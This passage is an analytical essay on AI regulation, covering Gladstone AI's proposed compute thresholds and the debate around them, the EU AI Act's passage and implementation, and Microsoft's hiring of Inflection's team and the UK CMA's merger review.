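Each step in the table is a factor of ten, so his ban would start at a hundred times as much compute as Gladstone's. For comparison, the usual rule of thumb is that training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The research group Epoch AI estimated about 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published with open weights in July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵.

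| Model | Gladstone | Mowshowitz, licences from 10²⁵ | Mowshowitz, licences from 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | Licence | Tests | Tests |
| GPT-4 | Ban | Licence | Tests |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Ban | Licence | Tests |

Gladstone's proposed limits would have made it illegal to train GPT-4, which was already a year old. TIME described the suggested ban as starting just above GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, but Gladstone's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is about half of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Mowshowitz did not want to force existing models off the market or give their owners a permanent monopoly. He also doubted that models in Gladstone's third tier were dangerous enough to lock up. That tier included OpenAI's older GPT-3.5, and he thought a leak of its weights would hardly matter a year later.

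He expected limits this low to gravely harm American competitiveness and push AI development abroad, mostly to Britain and other friendly countries. He thought the limits would also make a treaty harder to reach. He read Gladstone's plan for controlling chips as reserving AI for America and its friends, and he could not see why China would sign.

Edouard Harris replied in the comments on LessWrong that the thresholds were "solely examples and not actual recommendations", which showed how a regulator could calculate a consistent set, and that any fixed number might soon be out of date. The report's summary supports this. It describes an example regime built around a "breakout timeline", the time someone would need to train a model from scratch that equals the best available. The example aims for 18 months to reach GPT-4's level under worst-case assumptions, and the authors expected regulators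 to choose their own numbers. The best defence of the low figures is that they follow from how much warning the government wants.

Mowshowitz accepted the correction and regretted missing the point. But he thought the warning should appear wherever a reader might see the numbers on their own. He expected people to treat the numbers as a proposal even with the warning, and thought Gladstone should have used numbers it actually wanted.

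Mowshowitz was right about how people would read the thresholds. Ben Brooks, then head of public policy at Stability AI, which makes the open image generator Stable Diffusion, treated them as proposals too. Mowshowitz praised Brooks for actually reading the report. Stability AI's *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a filing to a US agency with Brooks as the contact, objected to another of Gladstone's triggers, which would also require a licence for any model that scored 70 percent on the knowledge test MMLU. The company estimated that this would cover at least 250 open models, with criminal penalties for people who developed or shared them without permission.

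Stability AI called compute thresholds "coarse proxies for risk", because no one had shown that models above them were dangerous. It wanted regulators to assess how much harm a model enables beyond what people can already do with a search engine, and how much of that harm remains after other safeguards. It also warned that American courts might treat a ban on publishing weights as censorship, as they had with controls on encryption software. Stability AI had an obvious interest in open models, but its point about cost is a good one. By its estimate, training a 70-billion-parameter model cost nearly $5 million, against $100 million for GPT-4, so a licence requirement starting at 10²⁴ FLOP would have reached far beyond a few giant companies.

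Greg Allen, an AI policy expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the US government was "extremely unlikely" to ban training runs above a certain size. He expected the government to keep using thresholds to decide who had to report to it, unless some outside shock intervened. Mowshowitz answered that Allen would probably have dismissed a reporting rule just as firmly a year or two earlier, and that there would be more shocks.

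### Better algorithms and a fixed line

The Gladstone report itself raised the most serious technical objection to compute thresholds, which is that algorithms keep improving. It conceded that this might eventually make limits on compute impractical. It suggested that the regulator could look into blocking the publication of research that makes training more efficient, but admitted that this might harm American companies and prove unfeasible. Mowshowitz understood the motive but thought the proposal went too far.

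One reader of his post argued that a threshold has to start well below what looks dangerous today, because legislators will probably never lower it later. A threshold that protected people in future might therefore have to exclude GPT-4, however silly that seemed in 2024. This argument supports numbers like Gladstone's. Another reader pointed out that a legal limit would encourage researchers to get more out of each operation, so the measure would become less reliable once the law depended on it. Mowshowitz answered that if superintelligence needs only about as much compute as the models of 2024, and would go badly by default, the world probably could not bear the measures needed to stop it.

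A recent comparison supports the objection. RedMonk (2026), an industry analyst firm, found that Granite 4.1, with 30 billion parameters, matched Llama 3.1 405B on the programming test HumanEval. If both had trained on the same number of tokens, the smaller model would have needed about a thirteenth of the compute. Many models now do well on HumanEval, so the result does not show that the two are equally capable in general. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) asked the more basic question of whether crossing any compute threshold changes a model's risks at all.

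Gladstone's MMLU trigger was a partial remedy, because it would catch capable models trained with little compute. But only models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP would have to take the test, and a well-known test is easy to game, as Gladstone's sources had warned.

### What became of the thresholds

Congress has passed no ban or licensing system of the kind Gladstone proposed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump repealed it in January 2025. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a note by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes a second Biden administration rule that used a compute threshold to restrict exports of model weights. The Trump administration also dropped that rule.

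California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, both use 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model. The largest developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, as The Paypers explains in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Mowshowitz thought this figure the most realistic for the third tier, but the duties are much lighter than a licensing requirement. Allen's forecast has been largely accurate so far.

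Mowshowitz also expected that nobody could keep models of GPT-4's class out of general circulation for long. Four months later, in July 2024, Meta published Llama 3.1, and Air Street Press, an investor's newsletter, wrote that an open model had finally caught up with the state of the art. Two years after that, OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) described the open-weight Chinese model Kimi K3 as challenging the best frontier model. No known catastrophe has followed from publishing models of GPT-4's class, which favours Mowshowitz's assessment of the risk over Gladstone's. It is weaker evidence about the much more capable open models of 2026, which have been available for far less time.

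Many models would soon have passed Gladstone's lower thresholds. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) listed 127 models known to exceed 10²³ operations by October 2024, and 94 more that probably did. Epoch AI later identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵, all of which Gladstone's example would have banned. Counts above 10²⁶ are less certain because the leading developers seldom publish how much compute they use. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶.

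A fixed threshold therefore catches more models every year as computing gets cheaper, including many that are no longer near the frontier, while more capable models fall below it. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to handle a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that it would catch only 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. This would keep the regulator's work manageable, but it would also release older models from the rules as the frontier advanced, even if no one had shown them to be safe.

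## The EU AI Act vote and Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff

The European Parliament approved the AI Act two days after Gladstone AI published its report. The Act and the report both use a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Gladstone's example would have made it illegal to train a model above that threshold. Under the Act, companies may train and sell such models, but they must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

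### What the Act requires

The European Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024, with 523 votes for, 46 against and 49 abstentions. According to its press release on the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the rules get stricter as the risk to people rises. The Act bans a few uses outright, including social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or character), emotion recognition at work and in schools, and building face-recognition databases from pictures scraped off the internet. Police may use live face recognition only for narrow purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack, and they need specific permission first.

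The Act allows high-risk uses of AI but attaches many duties to them. These uses include helping to decide who gets a job, a loan or a school place, and work in policing, border control and the courts. Suppliers must assess and reduce the risks, keep logs and make sure a person can oversee the system. People affected by a high-risk system's decision can complain and ask for an explanation. Deepfakes need a label, and the Act adds no new duties for most other software.

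General-purpose models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 have no single use, so the Act has separate rules for them. Their developers must follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer also has testing and reporting duties. The Act presumes such a risk when training the model took more than 10²⁵ operations.

The newsletter techieray called the Act's approach intuitive but questioned whether this threshold works. Better algorithms make any fixed threshold less effective, but the Act partly compensates by letting the European Commission, the EU's executive, include a model below it. The developer of a model above the threshold can also try to persuade the Commission that the model is not that risky.

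### The arguments over the law

Mowshowitz responded mainly to a speech announcing the result, without naming the speaker. The European Parliament attributes nearly the same words to Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian member who steered the law through with Brando Benifei of Italy. Tudorache said the EU had linked AI to the values its societies are based on. He called the Act a starting point, because AI would change education, work, warfare and the social contract. In the speech, he also said he wanted the EU's new AI Office to work with similar bodies in Britain and the United States, and wanted other countries to adopt the EU's approach.

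The best argument for the Act is that many people have no choice about the AI systems that affect them. A job applicant can't choose a fairer hiring algorithm, and may not know that an employer used one. EPIC, an American privacy group, called the law a major step in the right direction. DW's *European Parliament gives final approval to landmark AI law* (2024) quotes the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, who thought Europe could "set the tone worldwide".

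Critics from the business side objected to the paperwork. Garicano, in *The Strange Kafka World of the EU AI Act*, called for repeal and gave the example of a start-up that wants to build an AI tutor. The start-up would have to produce impact assessments and certificates, undergo audits and monitor the product for as long as it was in use. At least 50 authorities would enforce the law. A start-up may have to pay for compliance before it has any customers, whereas a large company can spread the cost over millions of them.

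Human-rights groups, including Amnesty International and Access Now, thought the law was too weak. They had wanted a complete ban on live face recognition in public places, and they objected to exceptions for the police, border control and national security. In those areas, people can lose their freedom because of a mistake and have the least power to object.

Mowshowitz despaired of any institution that could make Tudorache's claim about values "with a straight face" based on this bill. He also disliked the EU's habit of telling the rest of the world what to do. Tudorache had warned that AGI was coming and would raise "existential questions", but one commentator put only a 25 percent chance on this meaning anything like human extinction, which Mowshowitz thought was about right. He argued that a politician who understood the danger would not have claimed that the Act dealt with it.

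Mowshowitz had read only part of the bill when he wrote, and he hoped to find time to explain what was in it. The Act's introductory text does mention the dangers he cared about. It lists possible risks of large models, including problems of control when a model does not follow human intentions, and models that copy themselves or train other models. That text is not binding, but it shows that the drafters had considered more than privacy and discrimination.

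A week later, he proposed rules for the largest models that were also stricter than the Act's. The Act requires no licences, and its testing duties start at ten times the compute he suggested. He objected more strongly to the rest of the law, because he wanted to leave most everyday uses of AI alone and the Act regulates many of them in detail.

Mowshowitz found some support for this in a study of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. It estimated that EU firms had cut the data they stored by 26 percent compared with similar American firms, and that the law had raised the cost of data by 20 percent on average. If data makes up a fifth of a firm's costs, as Claude guessed, total costs would rise by about 4 percent. Mowshowitz concluded that the law had done great damage for almost no benefit. One reader replied that the benefit is privacy, and that most Europeans accept some lost business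 for it. The study measured only the costs, so it cannot settle that argument.

Mowshowitz also wrote that the real obstacle to the Act was "country vetoes", but no single country could veto it. In the Council, where national governments vote, the Act needed the support of 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Blocking it required at least four states with more than 35 percent of the population. Germany, France and Italy have about 47 percent, so they would have needed only one more country. He was right that governments had been a bigger threat than the Parliament, but that threat had mostly passed. Verfassungsblog (2024) reported that the member states' representatives agreed on the text on 2 February, ending fears that those three governments would stop it. The Council formally approved the Act in May.

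### Who would enforce it

The Commission's new AI Office, which was to supervise general-purpose models, had already started hiring. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted that it offered technical staff 3,877 to 4,387 euros a month, then about $4,240 to $4,800. Most technology companies paid their interns more than $8,000 a month. Clark did not expect a government to match industry pay, but thought it had to come closer if it wanted to regulate AI ambitiously. He admitted that allowances might raise the figure and that the real salary was hard to work out. Someone else claimed that the amounts were after tax.

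Mowshowitz agreed that the EU would have to pay more to keep good people, even if the figures were after tax. He still thought the job was a good opportunity, and the following week he agreed with several AI policy researchers that its influence made it worth a pay cut. Clark was asking for better pay for the staff of an office that would regulate his own company, so his complaint is harder to dismiss as self-interest.

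### What happened to the Act

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its bans began to apply in February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models followed that August. On 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed it. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

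Under the safety chapter, companies with the largest models must assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Mowshowitz had doubted that European politicians understood loss of control. Sixteen months after the vote, most of the leading Western developers had signed a document that included it.

An amendment has postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring to December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). It Postponed the rules for high-risk AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, to August 2028. Because of the delay, nobody yet knows whether these rules will protect people as Tudorache promised or burden start-ups as Garicano feared.

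The Commission has more power over general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate them, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

If the Commission used these powers against a developer that had lost control of a model, the Act would be working more like the law Mowshowitz wanted than the one he thought the EU had passed. However, the Act does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it might not cover a failure during a company's own tests.

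### Inflection before the deal

In the same post as his remarks on the Act, Mowshowitz reviewed Inflection-2.5, the new model behind the chatbot Pi. Inflection advertised that the model approached GPT-4's performance with 40 percent of the training compute. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, so Inflection-2.5 would have taken about 8.4 × 10²⁴. That is slightly below the Act's threshold, although the estimate is too rough to be sure.

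Mowshowitz pointed out that "approaches" can mean many things, and that the model was still behind GPT-4 on the tests Inflection had chosen to highlight. Inflection also boasted that the average conversation with Pi lasted 33 minutes and that one in ten lasted more than an hour. He found this creepy, and suspected that the average included time when people had left the program open. He had no idea what Pi's "extraordinary safety standards" were. Inflection's safety documents and commitments were clearly worse than those of the larger labs.

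He also remarked that Inflection seemed invisible. Britain's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, later found much the same when it investigated the Microsoft deal. Its decision, *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), describes Pi as broadly comparable to many rivals in general intelligence and accuracy. But Pi had a very small share of British visits to chatbots, and Inflection had not managed to increase or sustain its number of users.

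Inflection had raised $1.3 billion in 2023, and Understanding AI's *The fall of Inflection makes me more skeptical of "scaling laws"* points out that 22,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips were not enough to save it. Scaling laws describe how models improve as developers use more compute and data. Inflection's failure is weak evidence against them, because its model was competitive but the company struggled to find customers.

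### How the deal worked

On 19 March 2024, Microsoft announced that Mustafa Suleyman, Inflection's co-founder and chief executive, would run a new division called Microsoft AI. Karén Simonyan, another co-founder, became its chief scientist. Most of Inflection's 70 or so employees went with them. The third co-founder, Reid Hoffman, already sat on Microsoft's board, and Fortune (2024) raised the question of a conflict of interest.

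Microsoft did not buy shares in Inflection. The CMA found that it had made five kinds of arrangement instead:

| Arrangement | What it did |
|---|---|
| Job offers | Moved almost all of the team to Microsoft |
| Licence | Let Microsoft use Inflection's technology, which Inflection still owned and could license to others |
| Waiver | Paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring |
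| Credit | Increased the amount Inflection could borrow from Microsoft and lifted restrictions on how it could spend the money |
| Transition help | Lent some of the former employees back to Inflection for technical support |

The CMA blacked out the prices in its published decision. SmartCompany put the whole agreement at $650 million. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Inflection had raised $1.5 billion in total and used Microsoft's money to repay some of its investors. The payment would have covered about 43 percent of that total, so Inflection could not have repaid everyone in full unless it had money left over.

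Mowshowitz commented two days after the announcement. He thought Microsoft had avoided paying for the company and would only have to pay Suleyman and the other people it hired. That was much cheaper than buying out the shareholders, whose money he considered mostly gone. He underestimated the price, which was $650 million, and at least some investors did better than he expected. He also thought the hiring resembled Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff during that company's leadership crisis in November 2023.

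Inflection continued under a new chief executive, Sean White, and turned to selling AI to businesses. It kept Pi running, but in August 2024 it announced a limit on free users' messages. GZERO Media's *An inflection point for Microsoft* called what remained of the $4 billion start-up a "husk".

### Hiring or acquisition

Microsoft told the CMA that it had hired staff from Inflection in the ordinary way. Each employee chose to resign and accept a separate offer, the offers did not depend on how many others accepted, and some people stayed or went elsewhere. Microsoft already had its own chatbot, Copilot, and did not want Pi, its users or its brand. It said it had bought the licence so that its new employees could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit. Inflection still controlled its own products. Treating recruitment as a merger also calls for caution in general, because workers benefit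 when employers compete for them.

Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, thought Microsoft was acquiring Inflection "in everything but name". Mowshowitz quoted Tony Wang, an investor, who called the deal basically an acquisition that didn't need regulatory approval.

The CMA agreed with Thompson. Under British law, one company can take over another's business without buying its shares. The CMA therefore asked whether Microsoft had gained more than it could have by hiring people and buying technology separately. It concluded that Microsoft had, because the team had shared knowledge, established projects and ways of working together, and could start on Microsoft's products immediately. The CMA considered the team the core of the business because AI technology goes out of date so quickly. It thought the team and its know-how would have counted as a business even without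 the licence.

The waiver and the transition help also make the deal hard to describe as ordinary hiring, because employers do not usually pay a rival's shareholders not to sue, or lend the rival its former staff to keep it operating.

To review the deal, the CMA also had to show that the two businesses together had at least a quarter of the British chatbot market. It counted ChatGPT as part of Microsoft's share, because Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI, and Pi added between zero and five percentage points. Although the CMA rejected Microsoft's argument about what kind of deal it was, it cleared the deal on 4 September 2024, and Microsoft kept the staff and the licence. It found that Pi was too small to put much pressure on Microsoft or anyone else, that rivals could copy its features, and that potential business customers did not find Inflection's models more attractive than established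 competitors' products.

Germany's competition authority also decided the deal was a merger, but could not review it because Inflection did too little business in Germany. In June 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating whether Microsoft had designed the deal to avoid a merger review. Wang was partly right about approval, since the deal had already taken effect when the CMA began its formal investigation in July.

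By then other companies were making similar deals. Amazon hired the leaders of the AI start-up Adept in June 2024 and licensed its technology, and Google did much the same with Character.AI in August. *UK Regulator Deems Microsoft and Inflection AI's Partnership a Merger* (Jackson, 2024) pointed out that the CMA could now investigate such deals even when they are not formally acquisitions. Ronan Scanlan, a competition lawyer quoted by Steptoe (2024), warned that a vast number of companies might have to work out whether their hiring counted as a merger. He probably overstates the risk for a company that recruits a few engineers, because the CMA's case rested on Microsoft taking almost the entire team. But the CMA set no minimum number of people, so a company that hires half of a rival's team cannot be sure whether that counts as a merger.
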